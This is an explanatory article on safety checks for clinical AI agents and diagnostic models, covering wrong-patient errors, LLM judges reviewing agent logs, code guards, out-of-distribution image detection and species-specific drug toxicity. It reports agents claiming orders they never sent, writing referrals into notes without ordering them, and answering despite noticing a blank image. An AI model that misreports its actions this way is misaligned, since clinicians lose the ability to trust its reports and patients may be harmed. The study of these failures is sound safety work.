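An agent may also send the right request and receive data that belong to someone else. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, a preprint, tests whether agents notice. Six models copied diagnosis codes from the headers of emergency visits into patient records. They worked on ten visits at a time, all by the same patient, and could enter "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure. The researchers then tampered with one of the ten visits by replacing its header with another patient's, changing one digit of the record number, or shifting the patient's age.

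The agents usually copied the codes anyway. GPT-4.1 entered "UNKNOWN" for 17.4% of the swapped headers and flagged none of the smaller changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. Newer, more capable models may do better. But the agents' task was to copy codes, and a model focused on that task may overlook the rest of the page. A line of code comparing the two record numbers would have caught every changed digit.

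### Planting errors to test the checks

A hospital could have a second language model, called a judge, review the agent's work. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested judges by planting errors in correct work.

Ghafouri first had two agents attempt the MedAgentBench tasks, plus 15 new tasks on ordering potassium or magnesium. Each attempt produced a trajectory, a log of the agent's reasoning, requests, server replies and final answer. Ghafouri kept 193 correct trajectories, 56 of which were scripted because the agents had produced too few suitable ones. Nearly all the trajectories with medication orders were scripted.

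Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single error from one of eight types. In 60 of the copies, a request or an order had another real patient's number. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged the faulty copies and the correct originals separately. Ghafouri also ran a rule-based checker, a program that checks each trajectory against fixed requirements, for example that the patient's number is the one in the task and that the agent looked at the required laboratory result before ordering.

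When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct trajectories and about the same share of the faulty ones. Half of the wrong-patient errors left the final answer unchanged, so the judges saw the same text for the faulty copy as for the original.

The judges did much better when they could read the requests and the server's replies. With the full trajectory, they flagged only 6% of the correct ones, and their detection rates were as follows:

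| Planted error | Cases | Caught by the rule-based checker | Caught by the judges, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% |
| Order, or lack of one, that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported clinical value | 60 | 70% | 49% |
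| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% |

Wrong-patient errors were easy to catch because the task gave the right number and the trajectory showed the wrong one. Misreported values, where the server returned one value and the agent cited another, were much harder to catch, and the judges missed about half. Showing them the agent's reasoning made them worse at this, perhaps because the reasoning repeated the wrong value as if it were true. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had wrongly passed a trajectory, and in nine of them the judge had mentioned the mismatch but still called the trajectory safe.

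Tuning a model for medicine did not make it a safer judge. MedGemma 27B, a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges, including the untuned Gemma, missed none. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often MedGemma would miss an overdose in practice, but the four misses are reason enough for a hospital to test a medical model before relying on it as a judge.

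The checker scored perfectly on wrong-patient errors because Ghafouri planted exactly the kind of mismatch that its identity rule detects. The study could not measure the checker's false-alarm rate on the correct trajectories, because a trajectory had to pass the checker to count as correct. Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms are rare. Of 587 agent runs that MedAgentBench's own grader accepted, the checker flagged only nine, and in all nine the agent had failed to look up a laboratory result. The identity rule therefore seems to have raised no false alarms in any of the 587 runs.

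Ghafouri's trajectories are also simpler than those from real work. Each contained a single error in a short task on a simulated system that saved no orders. Real errors may come several at a time and in much longer logs, where a judge could more easily overlook them. Ghafouri also rated the potential harm of each error by fixed rules, and no clinician reviewed the ratings.

### How many of a judge's warnings would be right

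More than half of the trajectories in Ghafouri's test were faulty, and errors in a hospital would be much rarer. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, caught 85% of the errors and flagged 3% of the correct trajectories. Suppose it reviews 10,000 actions, of which 1 in 100 is faulty:

- It flags 85 of the 100 faulty actions.
- It also flags 297 of the 9,900 correct ones.
- Its positive predictive value is 85 out of 382, or about 22%.

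Ghafouri gives a predictive value of 25%, presumably from unrounded figures. Five false alarms among the 193 correct trajectories would be a rate of 2.6%, which rounds to 3% and gives a predictive value of 25%. If there were only five, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1%, which would make the predictive value nearly one half, to about 6%, which would make it about one in eight.

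The predictive value rises to 63% if 5 in 100 actions are faulty, but wrong-patient orders are probably much rarer. Clinicians in the health system described earlier placed about 54 apparent wrong-patient orders per 100,000. If an agent made them at the same rate, a judge that caught every one and had a false-alarm rate of 2.6% would give about 54 correct warnings and 2,600 false ones per 100,000 orders, though some of the false ones might point to other kinds of error.

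Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Ghafouri scored judges by the share of faulty trajectories they flagged minus the share of correct ones they flagged. The best single judges scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85.

### What to check with code and what to leave to a model

Fixed code is better for checking identity because the comparison is exact and the code gives the same answer every time. It can also block an order before it reaches the record, without requiring a clinician to read a warning. If the request includes a name and birth date, the code can also compare those with the patient's record, which would be a software version of the two-identifier rule.

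Other checks that need no medical judgement should also be written in code. A program can verify that the agent retrieved a required laboratory result, recalculate a dose from a given formula, and confirm that every order the agent reports was really sent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the safety requirements for agents in three benchmarks, including MedAgentBench, and found that code could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks.

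Telling an agent to be careful is less reliable than using code to check the replies it receives. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents faulty replies from the record system, such as another patient's results, an outdated value or an error message. They compared agents with no extra help, agents with a written checklist for verifying identity and evidence, and agents whose requests went through a layer of code called MedGuard, which rereads the requested patient's record if a reply contains another patient's data.

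| Model | No extra help | Written checklist | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 92.2% |

Each percentage is the share of faulty runs in which the agent still gave the correct answer, made the required changes and made no forbidden ones. MedGuard helped all three of these models, and the checklist clearly helped only one. With a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist. All four models are small, and a stronger model might follow the checklist better.

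Code checks can also make an agent perform worse. In a wider comparison, MedGuard raised the number of runs with a forbidden change to the record from 125 to 174 out of 202 for Llama, and from 22 to 71 for another small model, Phi-4-mini. Weak agents that used to get stuck on a failed request may have been able to continue and place a bad order. In another set of tasks, MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general one, and Qwen3.5's successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732, as the agent kept repeating invalid requests without learning what was wrong with them. A check that blocks an order should therefore give the agent the reason.

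A hospital also has to choose rules that let correct orders through. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to turn a written safety policy into code. Their identity rules require the agent to look up a patient before writing to the record, restate the patient's identity before each write, and work on only one patient per session. When they replayed recorded MedAgentBench runs, the full set of rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent with the standard tools had tried to write to the record.

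Those agents could not respond to a block and try again, so the result doesn't show how much work the rules would prevent in practice. But rules that stop every order also stop correct ones. The one-patient rule, for instance, would stop an agent that a doctor had asked to order the same test for everyone on a ward.

A model is more useful where the check depends on meaning. If a doctor asks for an orthopaedic referral and the agent enters a valid code for a different specialty, a program that only checks whether the code exists will accept it. A judge can compare the code with the request, and Ghafouri's judges caught 95% of such errors. They also caught nearly all the wrong units, though a hospital could catch many of those in code with a list of allowed units for each drug. Ghafouri's checker alone caught 71% of all the planted errors, a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, and the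 two together caught 97%.

Neither kind of check helps if the clinician gives the agent the wrong patient's number. A bar-code scan doesn't help either when a doctor places an order in the wrong patient's record, because the order matches that patient's armband.

### Errors that agents make on their own

Planted errors show what a check can catch, but not how often agents make mistakes. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 longer tasks, averaging 27 requests each, adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The record system carried out the orders, so the researchers could check what the agent had changed.

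GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models in May 2026, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. An agent had to pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5.5 left out details such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning more often than it reached a plainly wrong conclusion, which was rare. Agents also wrote in their notes that a patient needed a test or referral but never ordered it, so a clinician who read only the note could assume that the order existed.

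Claude Opus 4.6 made a contextual error in the case of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol because of long-term steroid eye drops and opioids. In this form of adrenal insufficiency, the body still makes aldosterone, the hormone that regulates salt. The agent retrieved her medication list, which included steroid eye drops, but concluded from a high laboratory value that she had Addison's disease, in which aldosterone is lacking too. It recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. The drug could have caused fluid overload and further raised her already high blood pressure. The agent also included an urgent cardiology referral in its plan but did not order it.

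An identity check would not have caught any of this, because the agent was working in the right record. A dose limit would not have helped either, because the problem was the choice of drug.

Agents can also act differently when they get the same task twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times with identical inputs. Using Llama-3.1-8B at a setting that allows random variation, the agent placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. In 26 of them it placed an order in some runs and none in others. Larger models may be more consistent, but a hospital cannot tell whether an agent is consistent by testing it once per task.

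No published study appears to report how often agents place orders for the wrong patient when no error has been planted. PhysicianBench could not measure this because each task ran on its own server with only that task's patient. Zhan and colleagues counted wrong-patient entries together with other forbidden changes, and only after introducing faults. In Mondl and colleagues' replay, the one-patient rule fired 50 times, but they did not check whether any of the actions that triggered it were mistakes. Ghafouri found that 25% of 1,260 unmodified agent runs broke at least one of the checker's rules. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and orders that the agent reported but never sent. Ghafouri gives no separate figure for wrong patients.

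Hospitals could collect this figure themselves. If the software logged every order whose patient number differed from the one in the clinician's request, staff could review those orders and count the real errors. They would need another method to find cases in which the clinician's request was wrong.

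## Detecting images a diagnostic model was not built for

If a chest X-ray with the correct patient number is sent to software that looks for disease in photographs of the retina, an identity check will not catch the mistake, and the software will usually report a result. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of VUNO, which sells such software, lists chest X-rays and photographs of the outside of the eye among the images that can enter the workflow by accident.

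Researchers call an image unlike a model's training data an out-of-distribution input. For some of these images, the model's list of possible answers doesn't include the correct one, as with an X-ray given to eye software or a scan of a disease not on the list. For others, the list includes the correct answer, but the image looks different from the training images because it comes from another scanner or shows skin that a surgeon has drawn on. A model may still read these correctly, though less reliably.

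### Why a classifier always gives an answer

A classifier gives an image one raw score, called a logit, for each label it knows. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zₖ is the logit for label k, n is the number of labels, and exp is the exponential function. The probabilities always add up to 1, so unless one of the labels means "none of these", the classifier has to divide all of the probability among labels that may all be wrong.

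Suppose eye software with three labels receives a chest X-ray and gives it these logits:

| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1 | 2.72 | 97.6% |
| Moderate disease | −3 | 0.05 | 1.8% |
| Severe disease | −4 | 0.02 | 0.7% |

The software reports "no disease" with 97.6% confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so a genuine retinal photograph with logits of 6, 2 and 1 would get the same probabilities. Anyone who sees only the percentages cannot tell the two images apart.

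A classifier can confidently label an image that fits none of its labels, because it learns only what separates those labels from each other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes the two animals.

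Medical classifiers also diagnose images they were not built for. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced chest X-rays with a photograph of a cat. One system they tested was an image-only classifier that judges each finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, separately. Given the same photograph for every question, it answered Yes 84% of the time, in effect reporting most of the conditions on its list.

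### How detection methods score an image

Most detection methods give each image a score and flag the image if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. The software flags the image if this probability is too low. This method needs no extra training, and Li and colleagues found that it still performs about as well as more elaborate methods on standard tests, but it would not flag the chest X-ray above.

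The energy score, a variant described in *BootOOD* (2025), uses the logarithm of the sum in softmax's denominator. This logarithm is 1.0 for the X-ray and 6.0 for the retinal photograph, so the score would tell these two apart. It fails when a foreign image gets a high logit.

Other methods look at an earlier stage of the classifier, where it has summarised the image as a list of numbers called features. A common one uses the Mahalanobis distance:

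1. Developers run the training images through the classifier and record their features.
2. They calculate the average features μₖ for each label k, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages.
3. For a new image with features f, the software calculates the distance to each average and keeps the smallest: D = minₖ (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ).
4. It flags the image if D is too large.

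The Σ⁻¹ in the formula gives less weight to differences in features that vary a lot among the training images. When the features are uncorrelated, D is the sum of the squared differences, with each difference divided by its feature's standard deviation before squaring. A difference of 10 adds 1 to D if the feature's standard deviation is 10, but 100 if the standard deviation is 1.

Diffusion models can detect unfamiliar images without a classifier. Developers train a diffusion model to remove noise from normal images. To test a new image, the software adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise, and compares the result with the original pixel by pixel. The model should restore familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the diagnostic model was not built for that image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025)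 also uses diffusion models to screen medical images.

Comparing a new image directly with the training images might work better, but hospitals rarely have those images, because of their size, patients' privacy and the developer's rights. In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) have the hospital and the developer jointly train a network to tell the new image from the training images, exchanging only the network's parameters. If the network learns this quickly, the new image is probably unlike the training images. The method did better than existing ones across 12 tests on four types of medical image, but it needs a new round of training for every image it checks.

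The simplest checks use only the information stored with the image. Medical images usually come as DICOM files, which have a header that records details such as the type of scan, the body part and the scanner model. A few lines of code can reject any file whose header doesn't fit the diagnostic model's intended use. This would stop the chest X-ray before it reached the eye software, provided the header is correct. It doesn't help when someone pastes a picture into a chatbot, because the picture normally has no such header.

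A header check accepts an image only if its header value is on a list, so it needs no threshold. The other checks need one, and developers can set it without any foreign images. They score images of the kind the model was built for but did not train on, and choose the threshold that lets 95% of them through. For softmax probability, 95% of these images score above the threshold, while for Mahalanobis distance or diffusion error, 95% score below it.

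Setting the threshold to flag 5% of normal images fixes the false-alarm rate but not the sensitivity. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on everyday photographs at this setting. When the score came from the logits, on average more than 60% of the photographs passed as normal. At those rates, a hospital that received 10 foreign images among 10,000 would catch at most 4 of them and wrongly flag about 500 normal images.

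### A filter for eye photographs

Developers can detect foreign images much better if they know roughly which kinds to expect. The VUNO study trained filters to separate ordinary colour photographs of the retina from other images, including chest X-rays, brain scans, dental images, pictures of skin and other kinds of retinal image. It used 61,143 images and compared two types of filter. One took 39 simple measurements of each image, such as its colour, whether its corners were dark and how round the bright area was, and fed them to a set of decision trees. The other was ResNet-18, a small neural network.

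Both filters separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.000 (where 0.5 is guessing). On 15,234 images from a separate test set, the decision trees classified 99.9% correctly at the lowest resolution and the network 99.7%. The filters used a fixed threshold of 0.5 on their estimated probability.

High accuracy is easy to reach here because only 597 of those test images were ordinary retinal photographs, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored 96%. An accuracy of 99.9% means about 15 errors. If all 15 were retinal photographs wrongly rejected, the false-alarm rate would be about 2.5%. But the area under the curve was 1.000, so a better threshold would probably have removed nearly all of these errors.

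The decision trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the network took 183, but 173 of those were spent loading the image and the model. A hospital server that keeps the network in memory would therefore lose little time by using it. The stronger reason to prefer the simple measurements is that they let staff see why the filter rejected an image, for example because it was not round.

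The foreign images in the separate test set were skin photographs, endoscopy images and wide-field retinal images, all kinds the filters had seen in training. The study therefore shows that a filter can very reliably recognise a known kind of foreign image, but not how it handles new kinds. It also may not cover smartphone photographs of the retina, which the filter might reject even though they show the right body part.

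### Ink on the skin and the invisible gorilla

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that detection methods tend to miss an unexpected object if it looks different from what the classifier has learned to examine. The name refers to a psychology experiment that found a similar effect in people. Participants counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit walk through the game.

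In one study, researchers trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether 40 detection methods would flag photographs that contained ink or colour charts. Most methods were better at spotting red objects, which are similar in colour to the lesions, than black, green or purple ones. With the Mahalanobis distance, the area under the curve was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Most people would expect the opposite, since black ink looks less like anything in the training images.

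Two further experiments suggest that colour itself causes the effect. When the researchers digitally changed only the colour of the charts, most methods still did worse on the dissimilar colours. The researchers also added small squares to chest X-rays and tested a classifier trained to detect enlarged hearts. Hearts look bright on an X-ray, and the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. After the researchers retrained the classifier on X-rays with darkened hearts, the Mahalanobis distance detected dark squares better.

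Feature-based methods lost an average of 0.071 in area under the curve when the colour was dissimilar, compared with 0.015 for methods based on the classifier's output. The output-based methods still aren't a better choice, because none of them scored above 0.77 on the real colour charts, whereas seven feature-based methods scored above 0.90 even on charts of dissimilar colours. But those seven scored only 0.57 to 0.70 on ink of dissimilar colours, so a hospital that had tested one of them on colour charts would have had far too much confidence in it.

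The Mahalanobis formula helps to explain this. Skin photographs vary a lot in colour, so features that respond to colour have high variance, and the formula gives less weight to differences in them. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions in feature space narrowed the gap, but varying the colours during training did not reliably help. Only one of the 40 methods, a diffusion method that measures pixel error, did no worse on dissimilar colours in all three skin tests, but its scores were mediocre, at roughly 0.70 to 0.77.

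These misses matter because ink also affects the diagnosis. The classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. The file's header doesn't record whether there is ink on the skin, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

### Detecting a foreign image and avoiding a wrong answer

Detection also depends on what the underlying classifier learned to do. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, trained 160 models on fetal ultrasound images. They combined eight ways of measuring uncertainty with four tasks, and trained each combination five times. The clinical task was to identify which of four standard views an image shows (abdomen, brain, femur or thorax). The other three were to identify the scanner, the type of ultrasound image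 and the mother's weight group.

The models then had to flag images from another hospital and images from African clinics with less advanced scanners. For almost every measure of uncertainty, the models trained to identify scanners did best. When the images to be flagged came from the original source but showed other parts of the anatomy, the models trained on the clinical task did best by far. So a developer who builds the detector on the diagnostic model, as is usual, may get one that detects unfamiliar scanners poorly.

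Wong and colleagues also tested abstention, where the clinical model makes no prediction on the most uncertain images. They measured its accuracy on the rest across all possible thresholds. The clinical model's own uncertainty worked better for this than the scanner-trained models' uncertainty, even though those models were better at recognising foreign images.

An image from an unfamiliar scanner may still be easy to read, so a system that rejects every such image sends clinicians many cases it would have got right. A hospital should use the score that best detects unfamiliar images to learn when its images have changed enough to retrain the model, and the score that best predicts mistakes to decide which cases a person should read.

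### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that small changes cannot fix the usual methods, because they don't measure whether an image comes from a different source than the training data, which is what the user wants to know. Softmax probability measures how sure the classifier is about which of its labels to pick, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far the image's features are from those of the training images. Both methods can miss an image from a different source if the classifier labels it confidently and its features resemble the training data. They can also flag an image from the same source if it is ambiguous and its features are unusual.

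Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them nearly the same features. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an area under the curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The opposite error can occur when a normal photograph contains several objects. The classifier gives no single label a high probability, so a softmax-based detector may flag the photograph as foreign.

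Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. Even with a very large model trained on images from across the internet, a detector that had seen the foreign images in advance could not perfectly separate them from similar normal ones.

Methods that learn what normal images look like, such as diffusion models, have a related problem. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in normal images and 2 in foreign ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A value of −3 is very rare among normal images, so a method that flags rare values will flag it, even though it is about 3,000 times as likely in a normal image as in a foreign one. A value of 1.5 looks ordinary, yet it is 2.7 times as likely in a foreign image as in a normal one. A method needs some knowledge of what foreign images look like to get both cases right.

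A model trained with an extra label for "anything else" may still miss foreign images that resemble the classes it was built for. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for keyboards and porcupines this way, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

The medical studies support much of this argument. The ultrasound results show that a detector's success depends on which features its classifier happened to learn, and the ink results show that a detector can miss a striking difference because its distance formula gives it little weight. But the VUNO filter, also an "anything else" classifier, worked almost perfectly. The difference is that a hospital can list most of the images likely to reach eye software by mistake, and nearly all of them look nothing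 like a retina. The argument applies mainly to foreign images that nobody anticipated or that closely resemble normal ones. For example, a chest X-ray filter that has learned to reject brain scans and skin photographs may still accept an animal's chest X-ray.

The argument also matters less when the aim is abstention. Uncertainty about which label to pick is the right measure when one of the labels is correct, as it was for every image in the ultrasound abstention test, but not for a chest X-ray in eye software, where every label is wrong. So a sensible system would first reject the wrong kind of image with a header check and a trained filter, then use the classifier's uncertainty to decide which of the remaining images a person should review.

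### An apple in a chest X-ray

Newer systems combine an image model with a language model and answer in text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so they could in principle say that an image is not an X-ray. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe trying to fool their own model, which the company Harrison.ai trained on about 6.5 million radiology studies. They asked an image generator for a realistic X-ray of an apple inside a human chest. Their model accepted the picture as genuine and identified the apple as a left breast prosthesis. When they challenged this answer, the model stuck to it with high confidence.

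Mall and colleagues call the error reasonable, since the apple in the picture does look somewhat like an implant. That resemblance also makes the error hard to catch, because a radiologist who read only the text would see an ordinary finding and have no reason to open the image.

The model's confidence score combines three internal signals, including how widely its attention is spread over the input. Mall and colleagues say that the score can sometimes reveal an unfamiliar image, and their example is one of the first X-rays, Wilhelm Röntgen's image of a hand. The model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.76, which they contrast with values above 0.80 on modern images. However, one of their own modern examples, a lung tumour, had a corrected confidence of 0.79. A gap this small on a single image is weak evidence that any threshold would work, and the apple shows that a foreign image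 can also get a high score.

The company says its own system rejects inputs it identifies as out-of-distribution before they reach a report. Mall and colleagues don't say how it does this, how many foreign images it catches or how many normal ones it rejects. They describe their results as early and qualitative, and no regulator has cleared the model for clinical use.

### Models that answer without using the image

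A system that combines text and images can also get the right answer from the text alone. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems for this, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question the same but replaced the image, sometimes with another patient's X-ray showing the same finding and sometimes with one that reversed the correct answer.

LLaVA-Med, a model tuned for medicine, answered Yes to everything. Mistral Small 4 changed some answers when the X-ray was replaced, but about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. Three other text-and-image models and the image-only classifier did use the image. But when the new X-ray had the opposite finding, these four still kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

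A medical language model that never received an image answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, more than two of the systems that did receive images, though always answering No would have scored 52%. On a subset where every finding was present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma 4, the best text-and-image model overall. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The test did not include the strongest commercial models.

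Commercial models can also rely little on the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, but GPT-5-mini and versions of Gemini and Claude lost only 2.4 to 8.5 points. The written case may have contained enough information to answer the question, or the models may have seen the questions in training. All the models confidently described visual details that were not there.

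Models that receive only images may also rely on something other than the finding. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2026) used patients' earlier discharge summaries to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray. Chest X-ray models did worse after the researchers adjusted the data so that this likelihood no longer predicted the finding. This may be because the models had been picking up general signs of illness, but Wang and colleagues attribute it to findings being harder to see in high-risk patients.

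A model that takes its answer from the question will give the same answer when the image is wrong, and nothing in the output will reveal the mistake. The model's confidence doesn't help much in detecting it either. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that average confidence in yes-or-no answers was about 0.79 when models got no image or a black one, and 0.90 when they got a random medical image unrelated to the question. A rule that sends low-confidence answers to a person would therefore be less likely to catch a wrong image than a missing one.

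Some models decline to answer when the image is unsuitable. Gemma 4 declined 86% of the time when given the cat photograph, usually because there was "no chest", but only 45% of the time when given random noise. The other two text-and-image models that normally used the X-ray answered No to every question when given the cat photograph, which a clinician would read as a clear scan.

A model may also mention the problem and answer anyway. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model pointed out that the image was blank in 35 of 60 exam questions but declined to answer only 4 to 6 of them. Software that relays only the final answer would drop most of those warnings.

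Asking such a model to check its images first is not yet dependable. *MedObvious* (2026) tested 17 models on 1,880 tasks that involved finding an image that didn't belong in a small set, for example because it showed the wrong body part or was upside down. The models were unreliable, and several reported problems in sets that had none. For now it is safer to use a separate filter to check whether the image is suitable and to have code stop the case if it isn't. Before relying on a text-and-image model, a hospital can also repeat Lotfinia and colleagues' test on its own cases by swapping some of the images and counting how many answers change as they should.

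## Differences between species, and whether AI recognises them

A dog's chest X-ray can pass many of the checks described so far, because the file type and body part are right and the record number may be correct. But software for human patients will treat the dog as a person, and if it then recommends a drug, the dose could be dangerous.

The most obvious difference between a person and a pet is body size, which software can correct for with one multiplication. Species also differ in how their bodies break down and respond to drugs, and no correction for size can account for those differences.

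### Why a small dose of paracetamol can poison a cat

A 70 kg person who takes one 500 mg tablet of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) gets about 7 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a 4 kg cat, the same dose per kilogram is about 29 mg in total.

People clear most acetaminophen by glucuronidation, in which liver enzymes attach a sugar-like molecule to the drug, producing a harmless compound that dissolves easily in urine. According to *Common UGT1A6 Variant Alleles Determine Acetaminophen Pharmacokinetics in Man*, such compounds make up more than half of the drug's breakdown products in human urine, and the most important enzyme is UGT1A6.

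Cats don't make this enzyme. In *Evolution of a Major Drug Metabolizing Enzyme Defect in the Domestic Cat*, Shrestha, Reed and colleagues (2011) examined its gene in 18 kinds of cat, including lions and tigers, and found the same four disabling mutations in all of them. They estimate that the gene stopped working between 35 and 11 million years ago. Animals that ate almost only meat may have had little use for an enzyme that breaks down plant toxins.

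Cats have to clear the drug mainly by another route, attaching sulfate to it. When this route reaches its limit, the rest of the drug turns into toxic products, as Hovda (2024) explains in *Toxicoses From Human Analgesics in Animals*, part of a standard veterinary manual. Within a few hours, the cat's haemoglobin changes into a form that cannot carry oxygen. The structure of cats' haemoglobin also makes their red blood cells easier to damage than dogs', according to Veterinary Technician (2003).

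Hovda puts the usual toxic dose for cats at 40 to 50 mg/kg, but some cats have shown signs of poisoning at 10 mg/kg. Dogs show no signs until the dose exceeds 100 mg/kg. A small dog and a cat can weigh the same, so size cannot explain this difference.

### When scaling by size fails

Small animals usually clear drugs faster per kilogram than large ones. Allometric scaling corrects for this with a power of body weight, often 0.75:

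animal dose = human dose × (animal weight / human weight)^0.75

For the cat, this gives 500 × (4/70)^0.75, or about 58 mg. The correction doubles the dose, although cats clear this drug more slowly than people do.

| How someone arrives at the dose | Dose for a 4 kg cat | Dose per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| One tablet, scaled by weight | 29 mg | 7 mg |
| Two tablets, scaled by weight | 57 mg | 14 mg |
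| One tablet, scaled allometrically | 58 mg | 15 mg |
| One whole tablet | 500 mg | 125 mg |

Only the first dose is below the 10 mg/kg at which some cats have fallen ill, and not by much. People also repeat the dose after a few hours, when a cat would still have some of the previous dose in its body. Plumb's (2026), a veterinary drug reference publisher, lists acetaminophen as contraindicated in cats at any dose.

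The formula works best when two species clear a drug by the same route and respond to it in the same way. Dogs provide several examples of drugs for which this is not true:

- Naproxen, another painkiller, has a half-life of 74 hours in dogs, because it leaves the liver in the bile and the gut then absorbs it again. About 80% of a dose is left after a day, so after seven daily doses a dog has nearly four times the amount of a single dose in its body. Hovda describes vomiting, tarry faeces and weakness in a case where a dog got 5.6 mg/kg a day for a week. In a 70 kg person, that would be about 390 mg a day, an ordinary dose.
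- Tramadol has the opposite problem. One of its breakdown products is a stronger painkiller than the drug itself, but dogs make little of it. A dose that would help a person may therefore leave a dog in pain.
- Some liquid forms of gabapentin contain 300 mg of the sweetener xylitol per millilitre. Xylitol is toxic to dogs at 100 mg/kg, so a 3 kg dog would reach that level with one millilitre, even if the dose of gabapentin was correct.

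Dogs also differ from each other. Many collies have a mutation in the MDR1 gene, which normally produces a pump that keeps certain drugs out of the brain. Doses of the antiparasitic drug ivermectin that most dogs tolerate can poison a dog with this mutation.

### Chatbots that know the patient is a cat

An AI system may fail to recognise that its patient is an animal, or it may have the correct species and still give the wrong advice. Most of the evidence is about the second problem.

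In April 2026, Plumb's asked ChatGPT for an acetaminophen dose for a cat. ChatGPT gave a dose and explained the calculation. When asked for a prednisone dose for a cat with a flea allergy, it gave one without mentioning that cats don't reliably absorb this drug or convert it to its active form, and need prednisolone instead. It also gave a dose of 5 to 20 micrograms per kilogram of the sedative dexmedetomidine for a ferret, whereas Plumb's recommends 40 to 100.

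Plumb's sells a competing product and published only a handful of examples, so the examples don't show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes. But the questions named the species, which means a system can be given the species and still not use it.

*PETQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, based on questions that dog and cat owners had posted on a South Korean website and the answers vets gave them. Eighteen models answered 2,000 text questions, and the 11 that could read images also answered 2,000 questions with pictures. Another model then broke each answer into separate facts and compared them with the vet's answer.

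GPT-4.1 had the best score on the text questions, 0.569 out of 1, and models did worse on the questions with pictures. Yet a model that rated the answers for helpfulness gave GPT-4.1 an average of 4.88 out of 5. This suggests an owner would have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one.

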